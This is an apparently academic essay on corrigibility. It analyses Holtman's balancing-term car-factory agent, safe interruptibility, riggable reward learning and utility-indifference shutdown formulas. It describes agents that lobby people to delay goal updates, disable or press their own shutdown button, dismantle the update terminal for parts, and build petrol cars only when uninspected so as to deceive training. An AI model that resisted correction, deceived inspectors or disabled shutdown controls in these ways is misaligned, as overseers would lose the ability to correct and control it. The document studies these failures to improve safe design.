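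We recomputed the best plans from the rules to get the numbers below, assuming that a fraction of a step left over when the update arrives still counts towards the delay of the attack. At all eleven levels, our results match Holtman's on when the balanced agent lobbies. The last column shows how many steps of petrol production the agent in the virtual future could get after the update if it started lobbying only then.

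| $L$ | Update under the baseline agent | Update under the balanced agent | Longest petrol production after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | after step 6 | after step 6 | 3 steps |
| 0.2 | after step 7 | after step 6 | 4 steps |
| 0.3 | after step 8 | after step 6 | 5 steps |
| 0.4 | after step 10 | after step 8 | 5 steps |
| 0.5 | after step 12 | after step 9 | 6 steps |
| 0.6 | after step 14 | after step 12 | 8 steps |
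| 0.7 | after step 20 | after step 13 | 10 steps |
| 0.8 | after step 25 | after step 10 | 15 steps |
| 1 | after step 25 | after step 6 | all 19 steps |

When $L$ is below 1, an agent that starts lobbying after the update can't delay the attack forever. Each lobbying action takes one step and delays the attack by less than one step, so the attack gets closer even if the agent does nothing but lobby. The attack starts three steps away and arrives after $3/(1-L)$ steps, rounded up. To keep petrol production going longer, the agent has to start lobbying before the update.

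At $L = 0.3$, lobbying is not quite worthwhile for the agent. One more step of petrol production would take three more lobbying actions, which would lower the agent's discounted total by about 3.19 points, while the extra step would raise it by only about 3.14. If each lobbying action lowered the total slightly less, the agent would lobby at this level too, so 0.3 is not a safe level of power in general.

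At $L = 0.4$, however, lobbying before the update raises the agent's total from about 158.8 points to about 159.9. The agent builds petrol cars for four steps and lobbies for four, which delays the update from step six to step eight. In the virtual future, it then lobbies for four more steps and builds petrol cars for one last step before the attack, which comes after step 13. If it had lobbied only after the update, the attack would have come after step 11 at the latest.

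That gain is very small, and it stays below 4 points at the other levels where the agent lobbies. But an optimal-policy agent acts on any difference, and the people may lose much more than the agent gains. At $L = 0.7$, early lobbying earns the agent about 3.6 points out of roughly 171 and delays the people's update from after step 6 to after step 13.

When $L \geq 1$, each lobbying action delays the attack by at least as long as the action takes. The agent in the virtual future can therefore start lobbying after the update and hold off the attack until the factory closes. At $L = 1$, it builds petrol cars for two steps after the update, then lobbies in every step from the ninth to the twenty-fourth. It leaves all its lobbying until after the update because lobbying earlier would mean giving up just as many cars, and discounting makes later losses count for less. The balanced agent never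 does this lobbying, because by then it is building electric cars.

Discounting matters only because it breaks a tie. Suppose the agent in the ten-step factory could lobby in every step, before and after the update. Holding off the attack until the end would take four lobbying actions, each of which loses it 2 points, so its total would be 192. The total is the same if the agent takes one of these actions in step 1 and the other three in the virtual future, so without discounting it has no reason to prefer either plan. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action in step 1 lowers the total by 2 points, while the action it replaces, in step 6, would have lowered it by only about 1.2, so the agent waits. In the original example, each lobbying action also delays the update by a whole step ($L = 1$), but the agent can't lobby after the update, so it has to lobby early.

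In Holtman's factory, the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful, which he finds encouraging. The balanced agent also lets the people make their update sooner than the baseline agent does at every level of power above zero. But the result for powerful agents depends on the people in the virtual future being as easy to lobby after a failed update as before it. They may well stop listening to the factory's control system, since they have just concluded that it is faulty. If they do, the agent can influence the attack only by delaying the update, and more power no longer removes the incentive to delay it. In a version of the factory with this one change and $L = 1$, the agent's best plan is to lobby during sixteen steps and delay the update until after step 22, so that the attack in the virtual future would come only when the factory closes.

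In the unchanged factory, a powerful agent also has a worrying reason not to lobby against the update. It calculates that the people could never stop it if it ignored the update.

### Why S1 and S2 still hold

The lobbying is consistent with both properties that Holtman proved. According to S1, the balanced agent always takes the same action as an agent with a permanent copy of the current payload. Without lobbying, an agent with a permanent petrol payload in the ten-step factory would build petrol cars for six steps, suffer the attack and build electric cars for four. Its total would be $6 \times 20 + 4 \times 10 = 160$. If it lobbied in step 1, its total would be $18 + 6 \times 20 + 3 \times 10 = 168$. The balanced agent has the same totals, so both agents lobby.

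In the first factory, the agent with the permanent payload had no reason to lobby. S1 guarantees that the balanced agent imitates that agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the imitated agent leaves people alone. That depends on what an update leads to in the world where the agent runs.

This also gives us a way to read Holtman's results. For each level of lobbying power, he records two sequences of actions, one for the real agent and one for the virtual future. If we join the real sequence up to the update with the virtual sequence from the update onwards, we get the complete plan of an agent that will build petrol cars for as long as it can. The balanced agent follows this plan until the update and then drops it.

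According to S2, what controls the input signal should not affect the agent's actions. We can check this in the ten-step factory by replacing the connection between the terminal and the core with a device that sends the petrol payload forever. The people still upload the electric payload at the terminal after step 3, but it never reaches the core. The factory keeps building petrol cars, and the people do attack after step 6. The agent earns 160 points without lobbying and 168 with it, as before.

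Suppose the device sends the electric payload after step 2, one step before the people go to the terminal. If the agent doesn't lobby, it earns 40 points from petrol cars and 80 from electric ones. The balancing term adds the 120 points that the old payload would earn in a virtual future with four more steps of petrol production and four of electric production, and subtracts the new payload's 80 points. The total is $40 + 80 + 120 - 80 = 160$. With lobbying, it is $38 + 80 + 130 - 80 = 168$. These totals are the same as under the original signal, so the agent still lobbies in step 1.

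S2 therefore holds, but the agent still cares whether the people send the signal. Sending it belongs to $x$, which S2 doesn't cover, and starts the three steps before the attack. An agent connected to the first device would still give up a car to delay the people's visit to the terminal, even though nothing they typed there could reach the agent.

This is hard to reconcile with the second of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, which says that the agent should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button. In the revised version of his earlier paper, Holtman says the agent in the new case is less corrigible than we would ideally like, even though it provably satisfies all five requirements. He can say this if "pressing the button" means that the signal changes. If it means the physical act, an agent that lobbies to postpone the update fails the second requirement,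 or at least comes very close to failing it.

In the shorter conference version, *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) claims only that the layer "will partially, and sometimes fully, suppress" the incentive to manipulate people. In the longer paper, he attributes the lobbying to the fact that people no longer make a single decision but respond to what the agent does over a longer exchange. Since people outside a toy world nearly always respond to a machine that ignores them, he considers it unclear whether anyone can remove the remaining incentive in all real cases.

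## Whether learning or design produces the incentive

When Holtman announced his paper online, a reader suggested that the agent's training data might teach it to avoid updates. The balancing term makes the agent plan as if the terminal did nothing, but if that were true, the people who had just used the terminal would notice and try to fix the agent. The reader compared this to telling a robot that standing still is safe. When the robot predicts what happens in safe situations, it will predict a lot of confused people who want to know why it isn't moving. In the same way, a learning agent might come to associate the terminal with people trying to repair the agent, and avoid situations in which people use the terminal.

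Holtman recognised this as the lobbying in his second car factory, but he called the effect unrelated to machine learning because agents with nothing left to learn lobby there too. He added that the training data would show a working terminal, because past updates had changed what the agent did.

The agent in the second factory already knows its world exactly and still lobbies, which is enough to show that learning isn't necessary for the incentive.

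Calling the incentive "unrelated to machine learning" is a stronger claim than saying it can arise without learning. A learning agent may have other incentives that an agent with exact knowledge lacks. It may also fail to develop the incentive to manipulate people if it never learns how they respond to a factory that ignores them.

### Holtman's learning agent

Holtman also designed a version of the balanced agent that can start with no knowledge of its world. At each step, its sensors deliver observations, from which it updates an estimate $X$ of everything other than the input signals. It keeps a record of the signals, the estimates and its own actions, and fits two prediction functions to this record. $P^I$ predicts the next input signal, and $P^X$ predicts the rest of the world. The agent combines them into one model:

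$$P^{L}(i'p'X' \mid ipX, a) = \begin{cases} P^{I}(i' \mid ipX, a)\,P^{X}(X' \mid X, a) & \text{if } p' = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Condition C1 holds in this model because any next state with the wrong "previous signal" has probability zero. C2 holds because $P^X$ doesn't take the signals as inputs. The agent can't learn a model that violates either condition, whatever the data contain.

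The agent then plans a fixed number of steps ahead in this model and computes the balancing term over the same number of steps. The proof of S2 works for any model that satisfies C1 and C2, so the agent is indifferent to who controls the signal from the moment people switch it on, even if its first predictions are random. A safety property about the outside world, such as never breaking a vase, can't hold from the start in this way, because the agent first has to learn what breaks vases. S2 even survives a faulty terminal that sends random values as the previous signal. (Holtman suspects that such a terminal could still make the agent less safe in other respects, since some learning systems might make more mistakes with it.)

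He also states, without proof, that the agent would behave the same if it never learned $P^I$ and simply predicted that the signal would stay as it is. This fits the proof in S2 that the signal's probabilities drop out of the agent's calculation. So any reason the learning agent has to lobby must come from what it has learned about the rest of the world, including the people.

But the agent may learn little from the record about how the people would treat a disobedient factory. Suppose it has lived through several updates. Each time, the people typed at the terminal, the factory switched production, and nobody attacked. To calculate $V^*_{[p]}$ at the next update, the agent has to predict what the people will do if they type at the terminal and the factory carries on as before. This has never happened, so the prediction depends on how the learning system generalises. The agent might predict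 peace, because peace has followed every update. Or, if it has watched the people deal with other broken machines, it might predict an attack. Holtman allows for a version of the agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. That agent could build a few petrol cars after an update and see how the people begin to react.

For the learning agent, Holtman proves a version of S1 in which both agents use the same learned model. He doesn't prove that the agent approaches the optimal policy as it gains experience. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proving this, but the proof would require further assumptions about the learning system and either unlimited memory and computing power or a sufficiently small world.

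### Foreseeing a reaction and caring about it

This suggests that learning determines whether the agent foresees the people's reaction, while its objective determines whether that reaction matters to it. Holtman doesn't draw this distinction.

We can see this in the ten-step factory. Suppose the agent believes that the people will attack three steps after a failed update with probability $q$, and otherwise do nothing. The balancing term then averages over the two possibilities, and the agent's expected total is

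$$200 - 40q \text{ without lobbying,} \qquad 198 - 30q \text{ with lobbying.}$$

The agent lobbies if $q$, the chance it assigns to an attack, is above 0.2. An agent that has seen only peaceful updates and puts this chance at 10 percent expects 196 points without lobbying and 195 with it, so it doesn't lobby. If it then learns more about the people and raises the chance to 50 percent, it expects 180 points without lobbying and 183 with it, so it lobbies, even though its objective hasn't changed. If the people really would attack, the agent's new estimate is more accurate, but it makes the agent less safe.

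Suppose the agent held the same belief but had a different objective, with the first payload giving 2 points for an electric car as well as for a petrol car. The attack would then not lower the agent's score in the virtual future, because electric cars would earn just as much. The agent's total would be 200 without lobbying and 198 with it, even if it were certain the attack would happen.

The residual incentive also gives the agent a reason to study the people who change its goals. In an online comment on the earlier, button-based version, Holtman argued that indifference makes the agent a non-learner on certain topics, because it gains nothing from finding out why people might want to press the button. This is true in a world like the first factory, but not in the ten-step factory with an attack. There, an agent that puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent expects 183 points. If it could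 find out in advance whether the people would attack, it would lobby only when that would gain it points and would expect 184, so it would give up as much as one point for the information.

### Familiar states and predictable people

In his reply to the reader, Holtman described a different kind of learner, one that uses Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries as it gains experience, without building a model of the world. Holtman thinks that even with a balancing term, such an agent would develop a drive to reverse updates so that it could return to states it knows better, and that it might block updates for the same reason.

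He gives no simulation of this, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent has often visited the states before an update and rarely the states after it, so its value estimates for the later states may be much too low. The balancing term compensates for the true difference in value between two payloads but does not correct errors in those estimates.

An objective that refers to uncertainty can also cause problems. Holtman considers a payload that deducts points when the agent's forecast of petrol production is too uncertain. This penalty discourages reckless investments and encourages the agent to gather information. But Holtman warns that the agent would also pressure people to be more predictable, because that would make its forecasts more certain. The pressure would apply to everything they do that might affect the agent, except their use of the terminal. He compares it to the signs and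 signals that make drivers more predictable, and says people could use the terminal to reduce the penalty if the pressure became incompatible with their freedom or dignity.

He has a similar worry about agents that learn people's preferences. Such an agent might become very good at modelling what people want, then conclude that its model would be much easier to maintain if everyone were addicted to some extreme drug.

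### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how corrections can bias an agent that is still learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The designers gave it the right rewards and never wanted this incentive, which arose because the robot treated the shutdowns as part of its task.

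Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy for a while, and the rest of the world works as before. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent achieves this depends on how it updates its table. After an action earns reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, two standard methods move the old entry towards different targets:

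$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if an interruption keeps the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the preceding action, and the agent learns to stay away from places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by having its update draw the next action from the agent's own uninterrupted policy.

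*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents the problem as a small test world with an off-switch and a button that an agent indifferent to interruptions would leave alone. It classes policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly, as not safely interruptible, along with Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can be easily repaired. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible, but doing so may change the policy that the agents learn.

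The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it couldn't do if people always succeeded in interrupting it at the same place. The agent therefore disregards some interruptions at random, but less and less often. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable world. Under the schedule in that proof, the agent still disregards an interruption about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. In both theorems the agent's disregard for interruptions becomes rarer, whereas Holtman summarises the work as making the bias disappear if the interruptions themselves become ever rarer.

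He compares the bias to lobbying because it could make future interventions more or less likely. But an agent without the bias can lobby too. Suppose we put a Q-learner in the ten-step factory, the factory starts afresh after every run, discounting is negligible, and an update works as an interruption that forces the agent to build electric cars. Now and then the agent disregards the interruption for several steps in a row, keeps building petrol cars, and sees the people attack. Its table converges to the values for an agent with a permanent petrol payload, which lobbies in this factory. So the Q-learner learns to lobby too, although it meets the definition of safe interruptibility. The proof relies on the agent occasionally disobeying, and this also teaches the agent how people respond when it does.

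Safe interruptibility has the same drawback as the balancing term when people announce a correction in advance. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should accept the shutdown and avoid leaving its work in a dangerous state, and they think meeting both requirements may take a completely different solution.

### Learning which reward to pursue

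The agents so far know their current reward function and learn about the world. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider agents that have to learn the reward function itself while they are already acting on it. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. With beliefs $\xi$ about the world, the agent chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

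$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The agent's actions affect this sum because they determine how well it scores on a given reward function and can also determine which reward function it ends up with. Like the chess agent with the buggy interface, it can therefore gain by acquiring a goal that is easier to satisfy.

In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 points under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would protect a learning process like this one from manipulation.

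- A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over all outcomes, is the same under every policy.
- A process is uninfluenceable if learning only reveals facts about the world that fix the reward function. For each possible world $\mu$ there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, such that $P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$.

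Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they think, asking either reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child can't change the odds of either career by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, that choice decides its career. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick its career by picking which parent to ask.

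An unriggable learning process doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

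A riggable process can lead an agent to behave badly by every standard it might adopt. If the child loses an extra point for asking its mother under both reward functions, it still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point it would get after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce a guaranteed loss of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

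Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a small grid with Q-learning, averaging over 1,000 runs. The agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away in the other direction. Money for the banker lies one step to the north and a stethoscope for the doctor one step to the south. The agent loses 0.1 points with every move. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the agent asks its father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 points, but averages only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer.

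They conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Holtman's terminal allows people to do this, and his baseline agent's incentive to obtain a generous payload is a case of rigging.

### What remains with exact knowledge

Holtman's argument about the second factory suggests testing whether each of the other incentives remains when the agent has exact knowledge of its world and optimises its objective exactly. If one does, more data or a better learning algorithm won't remove it.

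The attraction to familiar states fails this test. Under the conditions Orseau and Armstrong assume, a Q-learner's table converges to the correct values, and the agent then has no reason to prefer a state just because it is familiar. It would still have any incentive its objective gives it, including the incentive to lobby in the second factory. The pressure on people to be predictable partly remains. Knowing the exact probabilities removes uncertainty due to ignorance, but if people sometimes behave at random, the agent can still reduce its penalty by making them behave more regularly.

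An agent can avoid interruptions even when it has made no learning error. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state world and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 points and stay, or earn 1 point and move to the second. There it can earn 1 point a step, but people may interrupt it, and it earns nothing for any step they interrupt. Without interruptions, moving would be better, since it would be worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If at least half of the interruptions succeed, moving is worth less than 1.75, while staying in the first state is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. An agent that knows all this exactly, and counts interruptions as part of its task, therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

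Sarsa converges to the behaviour of this agent, which correctly estimates the reward it will receive with the interruptions included. Q-learning estimates the reward the agent would receive without them. A designer who chooses one of these algorithms therefore also chooses an objective.

The reward learner becomes more manipulative when it knows more. Armstrong and colleagues worked out two cases in which the agent knows in advance what both parents would say, and the other two cases follow from the same rules.

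| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Total it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | asks its father, takes the money | 9.7 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks its mother, takes the money | 9.5 |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | asks its father, takes the money | 9.7 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 |

In the second row, the agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. If it could have acted on its knowledge, it would have earned 9.9 points by going straight to the money. In the last row, it avoids asking because either answer would make it a doctor. Without an answer, it treats each career as equally likely and values the money at half of 10 points, minus the penalty for one move. An agent that knows the answers takes the money every time, compared with half the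 time for one that is uncertain about them.

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that its designers never specified. In online comments on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that plan towards goals of their own, Holtman described a simulated car factory where this has happened. The training process awards 1 point for an electric car and 0.5 for a petrol car, but training has left the agent valuing petrol cars at 1 and electric cars at 0. The training process inspects every $n$-th action and corrects the agent's goal if that action is building a petrol car.

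With an inspection every ten steps, the agent builds electric cars in steps 10 and 20 and petrol cars in the other 23. By its own standard, it achieves about 94 percent of what it could have without inspections. With an inspection every second step, it still achieves about 53 percent. With an inspection every step, the agent can't gain by pretending, so it builds petrol cars only in the first step and has to build electric cars from then on. Holtman had not fully tested the code, but the totals he reports agree with a direct calculation to within rounding.

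This agent already has exact knowledge and optimises its goal exactly, so its deception does not depend on errors in either. But if the training process had optimised its own objective exactly, it would not have produced an agent with this goal. Learning produced the wrong goal, and that goal and the inspections together create the incentive to deceive.

A balancing term in the training objective might be lost in the same way. Holtman thinks including one would probably help, because a training process that rewards corrigible behaviour is more likely to produce a corrigible agent, but he considers it an extraordinarily strong assumption that the trained agent would reproduce the indifference exactly. He would rather add the balancing term to the agent after training. This is easy for the agents in his papers, whose reward functions are separate and explicit, but he doesn't know whether or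 how anyone could do it for a neural network.

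## Agents that press their own button

The agent in the second car factory tries to influence when people change its goal, but some compensated agents would trigger the change themselves. Soares and colleagues found this problem in 2015 in a formula that closely resembles Holtman's balancing term. They proved that their agent would not give up anything to make a shutdown more or less likely, but then showed that it would build a machine to press its own shutdown button.

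### Compensation calculated one step too early

In their model, the agent first takes an action $a_1$. People then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, the agent observes what happened, and it takes a final action $a_2$. One utility function, $U_N$, scores normal operation, and another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The agent's full utility function combines them:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

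$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Like the balancing term, $f$ adds the value of the old goal and subtracts the value of the new one. The balancing term uses the values of both goals in the state of the world in which the update arrives, whereas Soares and colleagues calculate them one step earlier, after the agent has chosen $a_1$ but before it sees what follows.

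After a press, the agent shuts down as it should, because its last action can't change $f(a_1)$. Before the press, it compares two cases. If nobody presses the button, it expects $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$. If somebody does, it expects

$$E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

Both cases are worth the same, so the probability of a press drops out:

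$$E[U; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

In the earlier shutdown example, the agent could give up 1 of its 100 points to shift the probability of a press by 25 percentage points. Under this formula, it compares 100 points with 99, so it leaves the people alone.

The theorem also means that the agent maximises its normal utility conditional on nobody pressing the button. It can gain by choosing the circumstances in which a press happens, though not by changing how often one happens.

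### A coin and a small arm

Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can just watch the coin, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button on tails.

Watching is worth 5 points. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given that the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 points. It therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

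The extra points come from the compensation. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and $f$ brings the agent's total up to what it would have expected without a press. The arm has raised that expected total to 10, so the agent gets as much as if it had won the toss.

If an arm presses the button whenever the agent loses a gamble, the chance of winning doesn't affect the gamble's value to the agent. A gamble that yields 1,000 points once in a million tries is then worth 1,000 points. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to destructive actions whenever something goes badly, so that people shut it down.

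The agent also has an incentive to prevent presses. If people tend to shut it down when it receives very good news, those presses remove the best outcomes from the cases it counts, so it wants to change that habit. The formula therefore violates both the ban on causing a press and the ban on preventing one.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what we would expect to be true if we learned that we had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

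The problem doesn't depend on compensation. An article on the website Arbital, also called *Utility indifference*, considers an agent that treats the probability of a button press as fixed at 25 percent whatever it does. This agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It would then act as if the ticket had a 75 percent chance of winning.

One possible repair replaces the condition "given no press" with an intervention. The agent then calculates what would happen if something outside the model held the button up. In the coin example, this breaks the connection between the coin and the button, so the coin lands heads half the time and the gamble is worth 5 points with or without the arm. The Arbital article credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal of this kind. It also reports a suspicion that the agent might misbehave, because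 ignoring the real connections between the button and other events may lead it to treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

### The same gamble in the car factory

Holtman added the arm to his button-based factory. In step three, the agent can build the arm without using any resources and gamble that step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 petrol cars instead of 10. If it loses, it makes none, and the arm presses the button that ends petrol production. Holtman switched off lobbying and tested five different probabilities of winning.

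| Chance of winning | Baseline agent | Agent with the 2015 formula | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | doesn't gamble | gambles | doesn't gamble |
| 0.4 | doesn't gamble | gambles | doesn't gamble |
| 0.5 | doesn't gamble | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | doesn't gamble | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The baseline agent is the most cautious because, if it loses the gamble, it loses 20 points in the third step and petrol production ends three steps early. With Holtman's discounting, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 0.69.

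The agent with the 2015 formula gambles even at 0.3, when it can expect only 12 points from the third step instead of 20, because the compensation covers the loss, as in the coin example.

The balanced agent gambles when the odds are good and ignores the arm. If it loses, the balancing term is calculated from the state of the factory after the loss, so it makes up for the petrol production that the press cuts short but not for the ten cars that the agent gambled away. The agent therefore compares 40 points times the chance of winning with a guaranteed 20 points.

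This removes the incentive to take bad gambles, but the agent still accepts good ones in which a machine may press the people's button. When the chance of winning is 0.6, the agent lets the machine press it in four out of ten cases. Holtman counts this as a failure of the third requirement, which forbids the agent from causing a press.

### Undefined values and a 36-point bonus

When the agent is certain that people are about to press the button, the 2015 formula also divides by zero, which Armstrong tried to avoid with a quantum measurement. This happens routinely in the car factory because the agent can predict the press exactly.

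Holtman had his simulator replace every undefined value with zero so that the formula could run. With this change, the agent lobbied for delay at all five levels of power he tested, from 0.2 to 5. He points out that no other constant would help, since the compensation has to match what the agent is losing.

He then tried a variant without the two conditions, $E[U_N; a_1] - E[U_S; a_1]$, which is always defined. The agent didn't lobby at powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but at 1, 2 and 5 it lobbied to make the press happen *earlier*.

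The variant still starts its calculation one step before the press, so it scores the agent's last action again under both reward functions. Suppose that action was lobbying for an earlier press while building nine petrol cars. The cars are worth $9 \times 2 = 18$ points under the old reward function and $9 \times (-2) = -18$ under the new one. The agent receives the difference, 36 points, as an unintended bonus when somebody presses the button. Discounting makes the bonus worth more if it arrives sooner.

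At a lobbying power of 5, one lobbying action in the first step moves the button press from after step six to after step one. Without lobbying, the agent builds ten petrol cars in its last action before the press and receives a bonus of 40 points in step seven, which is worth about 21.3 points at the start. With lobbying, the bonus is only 36 points, but it arrives in step two and is worth 32.4. The agent also loses 2 points for the car it doesn't build, so if the rest of the compensation balances exactly, lobbying gains it about 9 points.

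The balancing term avoids the bonus because it starts from the state after the last action. The cars already exist by then, and neither reward function scores them again.

### When pressing the button pays

The balanced agent gains nothing from the button press itself, but it may gain from a side effect of it. Holtman tested this by adding two actions in step three, one that presses the button and one that permanently disables it. Either action multiplies that step's petrol production by a factor $F$.

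| $F$ | What the balanced agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | is indifferent between leaving it alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 1.01 or 1.02 | presses it or disables it, with no preference between the two |

At $F = 1.01$, the agent gains 0.2 points by interfering, which is enough for it to take away the people's only means of stopping petrol production. This follows from S1, because an agent that plans as if its payload will never change has no reason to protect the button.

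The balanced agent looked safer in the first car factory than it does here because every lobbying action there used up a car. If lobbying hadn't used up any cars, it would have been exactly as good as not lobbying, and an optimal agent could have done either.

When an agent loses nothing by interfering, the compensation also has to be exactly right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about situations in which an agent can press a shutdown button, prevent a press or leave the button alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about these actions only for their consequences. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers some prospect it foresees without a press to one it foresees with a press will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button. A tiny error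 in the compensation could therefore be enough to make the agent interfere.

A small penalty can make up for such an error if it applies in the right place. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple form of compensation for an agent that learns a person's goals. Once the agent reaches a state where people can press the button, shutting down earns it the reward it would otherwise have expected from then on. This doesn't necessarily stop the agent from avoiding that state. In one example, avoiding the state slightly reduces the agent's reward, so the agent goes there and lets people shut it down. The paper still describes this form of compensation as too brittle to be satisfactory.

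Holtman considers a disabled button more dangerous than a pressed one for most agents, especially if the agent disables it silently. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) even proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control and reached its off-button, it would press the button. The main objection the paper discusses, from Soares and colleagues, is that agents might manipulate people into pressing it.

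### Taking the terminal apart

An agent can also disable the terminal because it needs the parts. Holtman points out that S2 doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the signal inside the core.

We can illustrate this with the ten-step factory, without an attack and using our own numbers. Suppose a broken sensor has cut production from ten petrol cars a step to nine. In step 1, the agent can repair the sensor with a part from the terminal, but doing so means building five fewer cars in that step.

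- If the agent leaves the sensor broken, its total is $10 \times 18 = 180$ points. An update doesn't change this total, because the balancing term makes up for any loss.
- If it takes the terminal apart, it earns 8 points in step 1 and 20 in each of the other nine, for a total of 188.

The agent takes the terminal apart. When the people later try to upload the electric payload, nothing reaches the core, and the factory keeps building petrol cars. The gain of 8 points comes entirely from the repaired sensor. The agent would value any other machine containing the same part just as highly.

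If the agent could order the part from a supplier and give up only two cars in step 1, it would score 194 points in total and leave the terminal alone.

Knowing that people would attack the factory after a failed update would not give the agent an extra reason to keep the terminal. The agent already plans as if it will ignore the update, so it factors in the attack whether or not it dismantles the terminal. People would deter it only if they reacted to the missing terminal itself, for example by attacking the factory as soon as they noticed.

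For the same reason, the agent wouldn't give up a single car to repair a terminal that broke by accident. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them. But they prove that their own compensated agent would accept any loss in its ability to shut down in return for the slightest gain in normal operation. If it wrote the software for heavy machinery, it would make no extra effort to ensure that the machines obeyed a shutdown command.

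### Making interference expensive

Holtman proposes ensuring that interference always reduces output. If pressing or disabling the button takes substantial resources, the balanced agent will prefer to use those resources to build cars. He thinks this is usually not very difficult to arrange. It would also keep the agent from building the arm, if the agent can take the same gamble without one.

One of his designs reverses how the button works. People run a remote centre that keeps sending the agent signed messages permitting it to continue with its normal goal. A process inside the agent's core checks the messages, and if they stop, the agent treats this as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the centre's key.

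This design also helps if the agent takes the message receiver apart for spare parts. The agent then stops receiving permission, so it has pressed its own button instead of disabling it. But pressing the button may now be very easy, since the agent only has to cut a cable. The design protects people against the agent disabling the button, which is more dangerous, but accepts some risk that the agent will press it.

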